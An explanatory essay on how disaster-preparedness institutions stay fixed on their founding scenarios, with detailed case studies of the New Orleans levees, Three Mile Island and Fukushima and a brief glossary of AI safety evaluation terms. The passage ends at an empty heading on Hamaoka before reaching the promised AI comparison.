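# How preparedness institutions become locked into the scenario they were founded on, and whether AI safety institutions show the same pattern

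## What a founding scenario is and four ways it becomes fixed

Agencies and companies that prepare for disasters usually plan around one imagined event, such as a hurricane of a given strength or an outbreak of a particular disease. They choose it early, often after a real disaster, and then build, buy and train for it. They can keep planning for that event even after the evidence no longer supports the choice. Sociologists, economists and political scientists have proposed several explanations, which may also apply to the companies and governments that now handle the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI).

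The levees of New Orleans are one example. In 1962 the US Army Corps of Engineers, the federal agency responsible for them, planned the system around a "Standard Project Hurricane", the most severe storm it considered reasonably characteristic of the area. Congress approved the plan in 1965. Hurricane Camille in 1969 had stronger winds and lower central pressure than the worst storm the planners had thought possible, and in 1979 the National Weather Service made the standard storm more severe. Yet the Corps did not update its design heights after 1968, as Woolley and Shabman found in *Decision-Making Chronology for the Lake Pontchartrain & Vicinity Hurricane Protection Project* (2008). In 1985 its local office also declined to adopt new survey benchmarks that allowed for sinking ground. Walls meant to stand 14 feet above sea level might have stood at only 12, according to a local news article,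 The Lens' *New Orleans’ flood protection system* (2014). Hurricane Katrina overwhelmed many of the levees in August 2005 and left more than 1,600 people dead or missing and presumed dead.

### Why planners need a scenario

The levees, the agency that built them, the money Congress voted and the progress reports were all part of a *preparedness regime*, which means the rules, agencies, stocks, tests and budgets that a society sets up to prevent or cope with a class of disaster. The Standard Project Hurricane was the regime's *planning scenario*, the imagined event that planners used to size the defences and judge readiness. It was also the *founding scenario*, the planning scenario in force when the regime took shape.

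Engineers have to design a levee for a particular flood. The Corps chose a storm, estimated the surge it would drive against the shore, and then set the height of each wall, with some extra for waves. A health ministry that buys medicine in advance also has to decide which disease it expects and how many patients. People who run an emergency exercise need an event in mind before they can judge whether a response is right. Planners can rely less on a single event by weighing costs and benefits across many, and Woolley and Shabman recount that federal officials pressed the Corps toward this approach in the late 1970s and 1980s. But planners still have to choose which events to include.

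### When a wrong scenario counts as entrenched

*Entrenchment* occurs when an institution keeps its founding scenario even though contrary evidence reached it in time to act. Planners who chose badly on the best information of their day made a mistake, but that alone is not entrenchment. To show entrenchment, an investigator needs dated documents that establish when the evidence arrived, whether a useful response was still possible, and what the institution then did.

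The economists Liebowitz and Margolis draw a similar line, holding that a bad outcome matters for theory only if somebody could have avoided it with what they knew then. In *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000), the political scientist Paul Pierson replies that explaining how a society got where it is requires studying the unavoidable errors too. But the economists' standard is the fair one for judging an institution.

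The New Orleans record mostly meets it. The local office knew about Camille, the 1979 revision and the sinking benchmarks, and by the early 1990s it recognised in general terms that the finished project would fall short of the protection Congress had authorised. It is harder to say whether the office knew in time. Woolley and Shabman think it unlikely that a fix would have been studied, approved, funded and built by 2005, and they doubt that walls of the intended height would have prevented much of the flooding. Some canal walls gave way before the water reached their tops, and extra height would probably not have prevented that.

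Officials who knew of the shortfall might still have changed evacuation plans, pumping capacity or land use without building taller walls. Woolley and Shabman found no formal message about it before 2005 to Corps headquarters, Congress or the local bodies that shared the cost. By that measure the scenario was entrenched, though this may explain little of the flooding.

Four mechanisms can keep an institution fixed on its founding scenario. Each leaves a sign outsiders can look for, but each sign also has an innocent explanation, so finding one proves little by itself.

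### Regulators and companies that rely on each other

*Co-dependence* exists when regulator and regulated each need something from the other, such as data, expertise, access or approval, that a change of scenario would put at risk. It is easy to confuse with regulatory capture, an idea scholars associate above all with the economist George Stigler. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), he argued that industries as a rule acquire regulation and that it operates mainly for their benefit. They want subsidies, barriers against new competitors, curbs on substitutes and fixed prices, all of which the state can supply.

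One of Stigler's tests shows how hard such evidence is to interpret. In the early 1930s, American states limited the weight of trucks. Stigler found looser limits where the railways' average hauls were longer. Trucks threatened the railways least in those states, so he took the pattern as a sign of railway influence. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, relay another interpretation. Thinly populated states would also have long rail hauls, and they could allow heavier trucks at less risk because fewer people lived there. The pattern would then also be consistent with states protecting the public.

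In Stigler's account of capture, an industry gets favourable rules and politicians get votes and money in return. Co-dependence can arise without favours or bad faith, because the regulator needs the company's measurements and engineers to do its work, and the company needs the regulator's licence to operate. This is true even if the regulator wants to be strict and the company resents it. A new scenario would unsettle both, since it would call past approvals into question and the regulator might lose the cooperation it depends on. Stigler thought that only a change in a regulator's political support would change its conduct, whereas the remedy for co-dependence is to give the regulator its own source of data and expertise.

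The sign of co-dependence is that the body that can change the scenario has no source for the information it would need except those who would pay for the change. The same arrangement also arises innocently wherever knowledge is highly specialised. The people who run a complicated plant often understand it best, and a regulator may agree with them because they are right.

### Tests that measure only the expected disaster

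A *scenario-bound test* is a metric, exercise or evaluation that measures readiness only for the planning scenario. One example is the budget sheet that the Corps' New Orleans office prepared each year for the administration and Congress. The office reported one section of the system, the Chalmette unit, as 98 percent complete in 1994 and again in 2005. The figure measured the levees against the heights in the old design and took no account of stronger storms, faulty benchmarks or sinking ground, so new findings about those problems could not have lowered it. Woolley and Shabman add that the sheet existed only to justify the next year's funding, and that no Corps procedure required or paid for a continuing check on what the levees could withstand.

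In *Mission Improbable*, the sociologist Lee Clarke (1999) studied a more extreme form of official reassurance, namely plans for rebuilding society after a nuclear war, evacuating huge numbers of people after a reactor meltdown and cleaning up vast oil spills. Clarke called these plans "fantasy documents" that cannot succeed but still serve as symbols of control and order. Guillén (2001), reviewing the book, writes that such planning is meant to reassure an organisation's various constituencies.

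Most scenario-bound tests are milder than that. An exercise can be demanding and honest about the event it covers, and participants may come out better prepared for that event. The trouble starts when officials treat the result as a measure of readiness for disasters in general. An outsider can then observe a series of tests that change the details but keep the same event, with consistently good results because the tests can't detect other kinds of failure. But a wish to compare results from year to year would be enough to produce the same series, since it requires keeping the test the same.

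### Money and authority tied to a named threat

Congress authorised the New Orleans project to protect against a storm with a stated wind speed and central pressure. When those figures went out of date, the local office kept using them, partly because of how it read the 1965 law. A major change might also have sent the project back to Congress. This is an example of a *threat-labelled budget*, meaning money, staff or legal authority that a government grants for a named threat and that officials find hard to move to another threat.

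Pierson's theory of path dependence helps explain why such arrangements become fixed. He uses the term for a process of increasing returns, in which each step along a path makes another step in the same direction more likely because switching keeps getting harder. He illustrates it with an urn that holds one red ball and one black. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats. If the first draw is red, the chance of red on the next draw rises from 1/2 to 2/3. Nobody can predict where the mix will settle, but the early draws, which are largely luck, influence it most. Once the urn holds a hundred balls, one more changes the red share by less than a percentage point.

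Pierson takes from the economist Brian Arthur four conditions that produce this pattern, and a preparedness regime can meet them all. It is expensive to set up, its staff get better with practice at the job they already do, other bodies fit their plans to it, and people back the option they expect to last. Pierson argues that politics makes reversal even harder, because competition rarely eliminates poor institutions, politicians focus on the short term, and political rules generally favour the status quo.

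The levees fit this account well. After Hurricane Betsy struck in 1965, the Corps raised its planned walls by one to two feet with almost no delay, because construction had not begun. Later, a similar change would have meant rebuilding finished sections. By then the project's estimated cost was climbing from $80 million towards $700 million, and the local bodies that owed 30 percent of it were struggling to pay.

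A threat-labelled budget becomes noticeable when official assessments of the danger change but the money is not reallocated. This can also be deliberate and sensible, because a legislature may restrict money to one purpose to keep it from being spent on another.

### Evidence that planners set aside

*Outlier evidence* is an incident, calculation or expert warning that does not fit the planning scenario. The British sociologist Barry Turner gave the classic account of how it accumulates. Turner (1976), in *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters*, examined public inquiries into three disasters and found rigid institutional beliefs, distracting "decoy" phenomena and neglected complaints from outsiders. Whitehead, Jun and Waterson, in *Tough Love*, summarise the model he published in 1978 after studying 84 accidents. An organisation starts with accepted beliefs about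 a hazard and the rules that go with them. During an incubation period, events that conflict with those beliefs build up unnoticed, until one event makes people see them. The organisation then adjusts its beliefs.

Turner counted the recommendations of public inquiries as part of that adjustment. The article *Barry Turner* reprints his description of how an "ill-structured problem" enters the culture "in a well-structured form". This stage could easily produce a new founding scenario. Turner's cases all ended in disaster, so they cannot show how many organisations hold rigid beliefs for decades without coming to harm.

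His incubating events also go unnoticed, so they don't explain entrenchment, which requires that somebody noticed. Lynn Eden's work on American nuclear war plans comes closer to explaining it. US bombs caused massive fires in Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but later war plans counted blast damage and left out fire damage, according to *Whole World on Fire*, a summary of her book from CISAC, a research centre at Stanford. Eden attributes this to the organisational frame. Her definition, as quoted by the historian Thomas Hughes, covers what an organisation counts as a problem, how it represents the problem and what limits it places on solutions.

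*Response to My Critics* (Eden, 2006) describes how a frame becomes established: an organisation's history and goals lead it to recruit certain specialists, and their knowledge becomes part of its routines. The war planners had routines for blast but treated fire as unpredictable. Hughes had suggested that they neglected mass fire because they found it too horrible to contemplate or feared public revulsion. Eden replied that she had considered both explanations and found neither important. As late as 1992, officials decided not to rethink fire damage in the war plan.

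Her case also shows a weakness in the test for entrenchment, which depends on someone judging that the contrary evidence was good. A rival research community disagreed with the physicists who said that planners could predict fire damage, and Eden acknowledges that she chose to treat the science as settled. The Physics Today book review *Whole World on Fire* objects that her opening comparison of fire and blast assumes an explosion at ground level, which reduces the reach of the blast.

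The sign of this mechanism is a dated record showing that the institution had the evidence but classed it as an exception, as outside its remit, or as a matter for further study, without setting a date to return to it. The innocent explanation is that the evidence was too weak to act on. In New Orleans, a 1993 pilot study with an early computer model found that the revised standard storm would raise surges by one to two feet on certain tracks under one set of assumptions, but would hardly change them under another. The model could not reproduce the surges of known storms, so the Corps spent the years from 1995 to 2004 improving it. That was defensible engineering, but construction to the old design continued in the meantime.

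### Terms for advanced AI

In AI safety, a *frontier developer* is a company that trains the most capable general AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. It may publish a *frontier safety framework*, a policy that lists severe risks, sets capability thresholds and specifies the safeguards each threshold triggers. Testers run a *dangerous-capability evaluation* to find out whether a model has reached a threshold. The evaluation checks whether the model can do something that would enable severe harm, such as guiding a novice through making a biological weapon. The developer may run the evaluation itself or bring in a *third-party evaluator*, an outside body, public or private, that tests its models or reviews its safety claims.

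## Three Mile Island: planning for the large pipe break

The most serious accident in US commercial nuclear power happened at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. A valve stuck open, and the operators misread what was happening and turned down the emergency cooling. The mistake ruined the reactor. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, known as the Kemeny Commission after its chairman, John Kemeny, reported that October. It concluded that regulators and industry had prepared thoroughly for a much bigger failure and neglected the kind that occurred. Its report also gives dates for many of the warnings, so we can check for entrenchment.

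### Why regulators planned for the largest pipe

In a reactor like those at Three Mile Island, pumps push water through the core to carry heat away, and high pressure keeps the water from boiling. If the water escapes, the fuel can overheat even after the nuclear reaction has stopped, because its radioactive contents keep producing heat. Engineers call this a loss-of-coolant accident. The founding scenario of US reactor safety was an extreme version, in which the largest coolant pipe breaks in two and water pours from both ends.

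Regulators and companies had asked what the worst possible equipment failure was, studied it at length and designed plants to survive it. The Kemeny Commission thought this was a natural place to start. But regulators and companies then assumed that if a plant could handle a large pipe break, they didn't need to worry much about less serious accidents.

A large pipe break requires a response so fast that it has to be automatic, while a small leak can develop over hours, which gives operators time to intervene and also to make things worse. Roger Mattson, a division director at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, testified that his colleagues had thought of the operator as "a force for good". Leaving operators out of a safety analysis therefore seemed cautious.

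Licensing reviews reflected this choice. When Three Mile Island's second reactor was being licensed, the company and the NRC agreed that after a large break, a significant amount of hydrogen would take weeks to build up in the containment, the sealed building around the reactor. The Commission found that in the accident, enough hydrogen formed within ten hours to burn or explode and raise the pressure in the building by 28 pounds per square inch.

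The link between planning for large breaks and the design of the control room is less certain. The room had hundreds of alarms, some key indicators were on the back of the panel, and no instrument showed directly that the cooling water was turning to steam. The Kemeny Commission suggested only that "perhaps" the designers had neglected the operators' needs because they were concentrating on accidents too fast for operators to affect.

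### How a stuck valve became a ruined reactor

The trouble probably began in the equipment that purified water for the plant's steam system. Pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose, and a relief valve opened as designed to relieve it. The valve sat on top of the pressuriser, a tank that keeps the pressure steady by holding steam above water. When the pressure fell, the valve failed to close. Water kept escaping through it, causing a small loss-of-coolant accident.

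A light in the control room showed that the valve had received a signal to close, and the operators took this to mean that it had closed. The Kemeny Commission found that the company had installed the light after the same valve stuck open a year earlier. The temperature of the pipe leading away from the valve was another clue, but a poor one, because the pipe had been well above 130°F for weeks. Company procedures required staff to shut a backup valve above that temperature, but they had left it open.

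The emergency pumps started automatically and forced water into the system. The operators had no gauge for the amount of water around the core, so they judged it by the level in the pressuriser. That works as long as the only steam in the system is at the top of the pressuriser. With the valve open, pressure fell far enough for water elsewhere to boil, and the steam pushed water up into the pressuriser, so the level there rose even though the system was losing water.

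The operators took the rising level in the pressuriser to mean there was too much water. They had been trained to keep the level within set limits and to avoid "going solid", which means filling the pressuriser completely and losing the steam cushion. They cut the emergency flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. According to the Commission, the core would have escaped damage if they had left the pumps alone, even with the valve stuck open.

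The operators had trained on a simulator belonging to the reactor's manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. Before the accident, it could not show the water level rising while the pressure fell, so it could not have prepared them for this. The plant's written procedure for a stuck relief valve did not help either, because it left out the fact that an open valve amounted to a loss-of-coolant accident unless someone shut the backup valve.

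More than 100 alarms went off early in the accident, and the printer that recorded them fell more than an hour behind. Water continued to escape for more than two hours. The Commission estimated that the metal tubes enclosing the fuel failed in 90 percent of the rods. The containment held nearly all the radioactivity, so very little reached the public, but the Commission put the cost of the accident at more than $1 billion.

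The NRC's inspection office argued that there would have been no accident if the operators had followed their procedures for a loss of coolant. But the operators did not know they were losing coolant. *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*, a post on the nuclear energy blog Atomic Insights, argues that they were following their training and poor written guidance when they cut the flow in response to those symptoms. The Kemeny Commission held that the operators' action turned a minor incident into a serious accident, but that the utility, its suppliers and the NRC had left them unprepared.

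### The warnings and where they stopped

The earliest warning came in 1974, when WASH-1400, a large government study of reactor safety, found that small breaks were much more likely than the large one and could have the same consequences. The Commission calculated from the study's figures that an accident like Three Mile Island should already have been expected, because American plants had run for more than 400 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). The NRC had the study but did not use it systematically when reviewing designs.

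Relief valves had stuck open nine times at Babcock & Wilcox plants before the accident. The Kemeny Commission found that the manufacturer did not tell its customers about these failures or stress them in its training programme.

Nearly the same accident had begun in September 1977 at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer, when a relief valve stuck open. Pressure fell, the pressuriser level rose, and the operators interfered with the emergency pumps, apparently because they trusted the level. Little harm followed, because the plant was running at only 9 percent power and someone shut the backup valve after about 20 minutes. Babcock & Wilcox and the NRC both investigated, but neither told other plants what operators should do in such a case. According to the Commission, the NRC published a description of the event under the heading "valve malfunction" and left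 out the operators' interference with the pumps.

In January 1978 an NRC official pointed out that operators were likely to make this error, but the NRC did not tell the companies running the plants.

The next month, 13 months before the accident, a senior engineer at Babcock & Wilcox gave a similar warning in an internal memo. He wrote that if Davis-Besse had been running at full power, it was "quite possible, perhaps probable" that the core would have been uncovered. He urged the company to give operators clear instructions. His colleagues received the memo, but it led to no new instructions. The Kemeny Commission concluded that heeding the memo could have prevented the accident.

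An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, found the same problem by analysis. He asked how operators would respond if the pressuriser level rose while the pressure fell. His report went to Babcock & Wilcox in April 1978. The manufacturer took nine months to reply and never told its other customers of his concern. The NRC and its panel of outside advisers, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, also received his analysis but did not alert the plants.

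In 1978, an NRC inspector also took up the Davis-Besse operators' error. After about five months without result, he bypassed his superiors and met with two of the agency's commissioners, one week before the accident. They thought the matter serious enough to look into.

A notice from the manufacturer might still not have reached the control room at Three Mile Island. Analysts without a nuclear background screened the reports that came in from other plants. The reports could take months to reach the training department and might then wait months more. The department gave one two-hour class a year on experience at other plants. An order from the NRC to change the emergency procedure would have had a better chance of reaching the control room than a report sent for information.

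### Whether anyone had really overlooked small breaks

Thomas Pigford, a nuclear engineer on the Kemeny Commission, agreed with most of its report but thought it went too far in places. In his *Supplemental View*, dated October 1979, he wrote that engineers had known about, analysed and predicted accidents of this type. He thought small breaks needed more work, but he saw no reason for new fears about reactors. He argued that the safety equipment had worked and that the containment would have protected the public even if the core had melted.

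He also disputed the claim about hydrogen, arguing that an analysis of a break of any size would predict large amounts of it if the emergency flow was assumed to fall as far as it did at Three Mile Island. If he is right, analysts missed the danger because they assumed that the pumps would keep running, not because they chose a large break.

The Kemeny Commission criticised the rule that companies need analyse only "single-failure" accidents, because several things went wrong at Three Mile Island. Pigford replied that the name was misleading. An applicant had to assume at least three failures: a component failed, the plant lost either its outside or its internal power supply, and whichever further active component mattered most also failed. But all three are equipment failures, and Pigford himself wrote that analysts had paid too little attention to the operators' ability to defeat the safety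 system.

Pigford offered his first point in defence of nuclear power, but it strengthens the case that the institutions were entrenched, because it means they already had the evidence. The manufacturer and the NRC also had 18 months between Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island to act on it. The warnings mainly called for a new instruction to operators, which is far quicker to produce than a taller levee. After Three Mile Island the NRC sent out emergency instructions at once, but finding the right ones was harder. It first told operators never to override the automatic safety systems and soon had to modify that. In April it told plants with Babcock & Wilcox reactors to keep at least two main coolant pumps running once emergency injection began, and in July it told them to shut the pumps down. Even so, 18 months would have been enough to work much of this out.

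A more serious difficulty is that the NRC could have heeded the warnings and still designed for the large break, by telling operators to leave the emergency pumps on. It may have failed to do this as much because of poor communication as because of attachment to a scenario. The licensing reviews are stronger evidence of entrenchment, because the NRC focused mostly on the large break for years after the 1974 study had found that smaller breaks were more likely and could be as harmful.

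### Reviewing what happens at other plants

The NRC had collected a lot of information about events at working reactors but had no systematic way of searching it for danger signs. The General Accounting Office, the auditing arm of Congress, criticised it for this in 1978, and the Kemeny Commission found that the NRC had not corrected the fault by the time of the accident. Pigford agreed that the agency had no effective system for evaluating such data.

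A systematic review of operating experience makes someone responsible for reading the reports from every plant, asking what would have happened in less lucky circumstances, and telling everyone with similar equipment. At Davis-Besse, the obvious question was what the same error would have done at full power. The Babcock & Wilcox engineer asked it on his own initiative, but a systematic review would have required someone to ask it. The method suits outlier evidence because it examines events because they happened, whether or not they match the planning scenario.

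In 1979 the NRC set up an Office for Analysis and Evaluation of Operational Data to do this work. The companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations and the Nuclear Safety Analysis Center, and began to insure one another against the cost of replacing lost power. Pigford saw these steps as a sign that industry attitudes had changed. The NRC also set out to improve simulators so that operators could practise handling combinations of failures and errors, as NRC's *Task I.A.4* records.

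Safety problems can go unfixed even after they have been found. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1999), a report by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, alleged that the NRC had let significant safety problems go unfixed for years. It drew on a two-year investigation and an analysis of the agency's own data. The group was campaigning for tougher regulation, but the Kemeny Commission had made a similar complaint in 1979 about a lack of "closure", meaning that people raised and studied safety issues without settling them. Regulators also have to be willing to learn from accidents abroad, which Japanese regulators largely failed to do before the 2011 Fukushima accident.

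### Which of the four mechanisms the record shows

The best-documented part of the pattern is that the NRC set aside outlier evidence. Besides setting aside warnings about operators, it could postpone a safety problem that affected several plants by calling it "generic", which allowed it to license any one of them without solving the problem. In 1976 its outside advisers asked for further study of possible accidents, including unlikely ones, before Three Mile Island's second reactor began commercial operation. The staff classed the request as generic, and the reactor received its licence two years later with the matter still unresolved, according to the Commission. Weak evidence would be an innocent explanation, but it does not fit Davis-Besse, where the error had actually occurred. Disorganisation is a better explanation, since the NRC's offices rarely exchanged information, but it does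 not explain why the agency could license a reactor with such a question unresolved.

Three Mile Island also shows scenario-bound tests. The NRC concentrated its reviews on equipment labelled "safety-related", and neither the relief valve nor its backup had that label. Each was judged not to need it because the other valve was there. The company's quality checks followed the same list, so a plant could meet the requirements without anyone reviewing the relief valve's quality. Pigford blamed the safety analyses, which took no account of poor training and procedures, rather than the list. Either way, good results were little evidence of how the plant would cope with a stuck valve and confused operators.

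The NRC and the industry were co-dependent, but this explains less. The utility made the first decision about which equipment counted as safety-related. Inspectors relied heavily on its records, and the main inspector for the reactor completed a visit shortly before the accident without physically examining any equipment. Companies had a financial reason not to report problems that might lead to stricter rules. The Kemeny Commission noted that some utilities in turn had to rely on the NRC and their suppliers for expertise. But the NRC had independent information about this danger, from the Tennessee Valley Authority's analysis and its own staff's warnings, and failed to act on it. Pigford even saw the opposite problem, a relationship so adversarial that it kept the NRC and the industry from sharing technical knowledge.

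The record does not show a budget tied to a named threat. By the final safety review, a company had spent or committed hundreds of millions of dollars on a plant, which could make the NRC reluctant to order major changes, but that money was for generating electricity. The closest parallel is a dispute over a legal requirement. From 1975 the NRC considered requiring better instruments for diagnosing accidents. The Atomic Industrial Forum, an industry association, objected, partly because the instruments would cover accidents beyond those that plants had to be designed for. The Kemeny Commission found that this opposition delayed the requirement. Pigford replied that the NRC's request seemed to lack a technical basis and that Three Mile Island's instruments had enough range, although the control room displayed only part of it. The NRC could have imposed the requirement anyway, so the obstacle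 was industry resistance rather than a limit on the agency's authority.

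## Fukushima: a regulator and an industry that relied on each other

On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9.0 earthquake off north-eastern Japan sent a tsunami over the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. The plant lost the electricity it needed to cool its reactors, three of them melted down, and about 150,000 people had to evacuate. Warnings had failed to pass between offices before Three Mile Island, but the regulator and Fukushima's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had shared information about the danger since 2006.

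Japan's parliament, the Diet, set up an inquiry with the power to demand documents. In July 2012 the inquiry published *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (NAIIC, 2012), which called the accident "manmade" and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO. The cabinet, a private foundation and TEPCO each ran a separate inquiry. *Lessons From Fukushima* (2013), a comparison of all four, found that they mostly agreed that preparation was poor and oversight was weak, although TEPCO's report differed on some points.

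### The plant's founding assumptions

Construction of the plant began in 1967, when planners believed that the area had very little seismic activity. They designed it to withstand shaking of up to 265 gal, a little over a quarter of the acceleration due to gravity. NAIIC called this limit remarkably low. In 2008 TEPCO used 600 gal in a new assessment, but by the time of the earthquake it had not reinforced the three reactors that melted down.

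The plant's original tsunami scenario was also mild. TEPCO first designed for a tsunami of 3.1 metres, the height that waves from Chile's 1960 earthquake had reached at a nearby port. It raised the estimate to 5.7 metres in 2002 and to 6.1 metres in 2009, and altered some equipment to match. The 2011 tsunami reached about 14 metres. The pumps that drew in seawater for cooling stood about 4 metres above sea level, and the ground around the damaged reactors was at about 10 metres.

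Regulators also assumed that no plant would be without power for long. In the usual version of a station blackout, the loss of both outside power and the main backup generators, the batteries still work, so operators can read their instruments. At Fukushima the earthquake cut the outside power, and the tsunami flooded the generators and, at three reactors, the battery supply. TEPCO's emergency manual was of little use because it was written for staff who could monitor the reactors.

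### How the regulator and the companies protected the scenario

The most direct evidence that the regulator and the industry relied on each other concerns blackouts. The regulator told the power companies that they did not need to consider a blackout, because the probability was small and other measures were in place. It then asked them to write a report explaining why they did not need to consider one. Regulators often have good reason to ask companies for analysis, but in this case the regulator had already decided on the conclusion. NAIIC obtained the evidence only by using its legal powers, after the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), the main regulator, had failed to answer several requests.

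NISA also relied on others for its tsunami standard, using a method from the Japan Society of Civil Engineers that produced TEPCO's 5.7-metre estimate. NAIIC found that the society had chosen the method through an unclear process in which the power companies were improperly involved, and that NISA adopted it without checking whether it was valid. Company engineers may have known more about the subject than anyone at NISA, but if so, NISA could not tell whether they were right.

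Rules for severe accidents, in which the reactor core is badly damaged, were looser still. In 1991 a panel of the Nuclear Safety Commission, which wrote the safety guidelines, left measures against such accidents to the companies' "technical competency" and "expertise". The companies planned for internal problems such as human error, but not for earthquakes or tsunamis. Some of their emergency equipment was less robust than the equipment for normal operation. When regulators began moving towards binding rules in 2010, the companies' association, the Federation of Electric Power Companies, lobbied to slow them down.

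TEPCO also postponed a deadline on its own authority. In 2006 the Nuclear Safety Commission issued new earthquake guidelines, which also covered tsunamis, and NISA told companies to check their existing plants against them by June 2009. TEPCO submitted interim reports that covered each reactor building but only a few of the other important systems, then decided internally to finish the checks in January 2016. According to NAIIC, NISA knew that the plant needed reinforcement but did not make TEPCO keep to the schedule.

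The link between the missing reinforcements and the accident is less certain. NAIIC suspected that the earthquake had damaged the first reactor before the tsunami arrived. *Lessons From Fukushima* recounts that the other three inquiries, including the government's, attributed the critical damage to the tsunami. If they were right, the delay mattered mainly because it put off the tsunami review.

### What each side stood to lose

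NAIIC found that the companies resisted new rules to avoid lawsuits and to avoid refits that would interrupt reactor operation. A stricter standard would have implied that existing plants were not safe enough, and opponents could have quoted it in court. Nuclear power was also becoming less profitable, and TEPCO's managers were trying to cut costs. They discussed the risks of losing public trust and of running the reactors for fewer hours, but never the risk of a severe accident.

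The regulators also had an interest in nuclear power being seen as safe. They had assured the public for years that it was, and NISA belonged to the ministry that promoted it. In 2006 the Nuclear Safety Commission began revising its emergency guidelines to match new international standards. It worried that extra precautions would alarm residents who had been repeatedly told that nuclear power was safe, and that they would also become alarmed about a project to use plutonium fuel in ordinary reactors. It did not substantially adopt the standards, and was still reviewing the guidelines when the accident happened.

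NAIIC called this "regulatory capture" and attributed it partly to the regulators' lack of expertise. But its evidence fits co-dependence better than Stigler's account, in which an industry gets the regulation it wants. TEPCO weakened the rules but also deferred to the ministry and left it to take responsibility. Both sides had said the plants were safe, so a new scenario would have embarrassed both.

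The regulator did have another source of information about tsunamis, however. Government earthquake experts had published a warning in 2002.

### TEPCO's tsunami calculation

The Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion, a government body, warned that a major tsunami-producing earthquake could occur anywhere along the deep-sea trench off north-eastern Japan, including off Fukushima, where none had been recorded. It put the chance of such an earthquake somewhere along the trench at about 20 percent within 30 years. The civil engineers' method did not include such an earthquake off Fukushima.

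In March 2008 a TEPCO subsidiary calculated that the tsunami from such an earthquake could reach 15.7 metres at the plant. Staff presented the result that June to Sakae Muto, then deputy head of the nuclear division. In July he decided to ask the Society of Civil Engineers to study the forecast and, in the meantime, to keep using the existing method. TEPCO gave NISA the figure on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami.

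Muto argued in his defence that the forecast was unreliable, and the Headquarters itself had rated its confidence in the estimate as fairly low. Further study was a reasonable response to that uncertainty, but the plant kept running without added protection in the meantime. NAIIC argued that sound managers take precautions when a risk is undeniable, even if scientists have not confirmed the details.

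Japanese courts have mostly sided with the former executives and the state. The Tokyo District Court acquitted Muto and two others of criminal negligence in 2019, and the Supreme Court upheld the acquittals of the two surviving defendants in March 2025. In a separate shareholder suit, the district court ordered four former executives in 2022 to pay TEPCO about 13 trillion yen, but the Tokyo High Court reversed the order in June 2025.

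The Supreme Court ruled in June 2022, by three votes to one, that the state did not have to pay damages to evacuees. The real tsunami was much larger than the one TEPCO had calculated in 2008 and came from a different direction, so the majority thought that a seawall built to that estimate would probably not have prevented the accident. The dissenting judge thought that the state should have required watertight protection for buildings and equipment in addition to a seawall.

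The case for entrenchment requires that a useful response was still possible, so the majority's reasoning weakens it. But a seawall was not the only option. An air-cooled generator at the sixth reactor survived the tsunami, and the fifth and sixth reactors avoided core damage, though both were already shut down for inspection. NAIIC also thought the accident might have been preventable if NISA had passed along safety measures that the United States ordered after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The central question in the criminal trial was whether the executives should have shut the plant down, and waterproofing a generator room would have required much less evidence than a shutdown.

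### Why other plants escaped

The Onagawa plant, owned by Tohoku Electric, was closer to the earthquake and faced a tsunami of about 13 metres. Its main site stood 14.8 metres above sea level, but the earthquake lowered the ground by about a metre, so the water came within a metre of it. The reactors shut down safely. When the company planned the plant, it estimated a tsunami of only about 3 metres, but Yanosuke Hirai, a former vice-president, had pressed for a much higher site because of tsunamis in the distant past.

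Onagawa shows that a Japanese company under the same regulators could choose a safer design. It was also lucky that one of its five outside power lines kept working. *Lessons From Fukushima* notes that NAIIC called the escape of Onagawa and another plant, Tokai Daini, a "lucky coincidence", since neither had prepared properly for a tsunami. Because Onagawa was built high from the start, it is an example of a better founding scenario rather than of an institution that later revised its scenario.

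The owner of the Tokai Daini nuclear plant began raising the walls around its seawater pumps after the local prefecture published a new tsunami estimate in 2007. The work was not quite finished when the tsunami hit in March 2011, and one of the three pumps serving the emergency generators flooded, but the other two kept working. The tsunami was much smaller there than at Fukushima, but the case shows that an owner could act on a new estimate within a few years.

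These examples also count against the best-known explanation of the accident, which blames Japanese culture. NAIIC's chairman, Kiyoshi Kurokawa, wrote in his introduction that the disaster was "Made in Japan". He blamed "reflexive obedience", groupism, insularity and a reluctance to question authority, and suggested that other Japanese people in the same positions might have acted no differently. But Tohoku Electric's managers were Japanese too, and American regulators had dismissed warnings before Three Mile Island. TEPCO was also not especially obedient, since it lobbied against rules and moved its own deadline.

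Kurokawa's explanation is more convincing on institutions than on culture. He wrote that bureaucrats saw defending their own organisation as their first duty, and that the same bureaucracy promoted and regulated nuclear power. The report's conclusions likewise trace the accident to organisations and rules. Culture may have made it harder for individuals to object, but it does not explain why two Japanese companies prepared so differently.

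### Drills that left out the disaster

Japan's government limited its national nuclear emergency drills to scenarios that excluded severe accidents and accidents combined with natural disasters. A 2007 earthquake in Niigata had made the possibility of a combined disaster obvious, but NISA continued to treat it as improbable. NAIIC concluded that the drills lost substance as they grew larger, and that officials held them mainly for show.

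The drills regularly used SPEEDI, a computer system that needs data on how much radioactive material a plant is releasing to predict where the material will spread. Those data were unavailable during the accident, so officials could not use SPEEDI's results to set evacuation zones. Some of the people involved had known about this limitation, but nobody had changed the system or provided an adequate substitute.

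Fukushima Prefecture's disaster plan also assumed that a nuclear accident would not coincide with an earthquake and tsunami. Only one of the prefecture's 24 fixed radiation monitors still worked after the earthquake and tsunami. Neither the prefecture nor the central government knew what the other was doing, and they issued different evacuation orders half an hour apart. In NAIIC's survey of people from the evacuation zones, fewer than 15 percent said they had received evacuation training for a nuclear disaster.

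### Hamaoka and the new regulator

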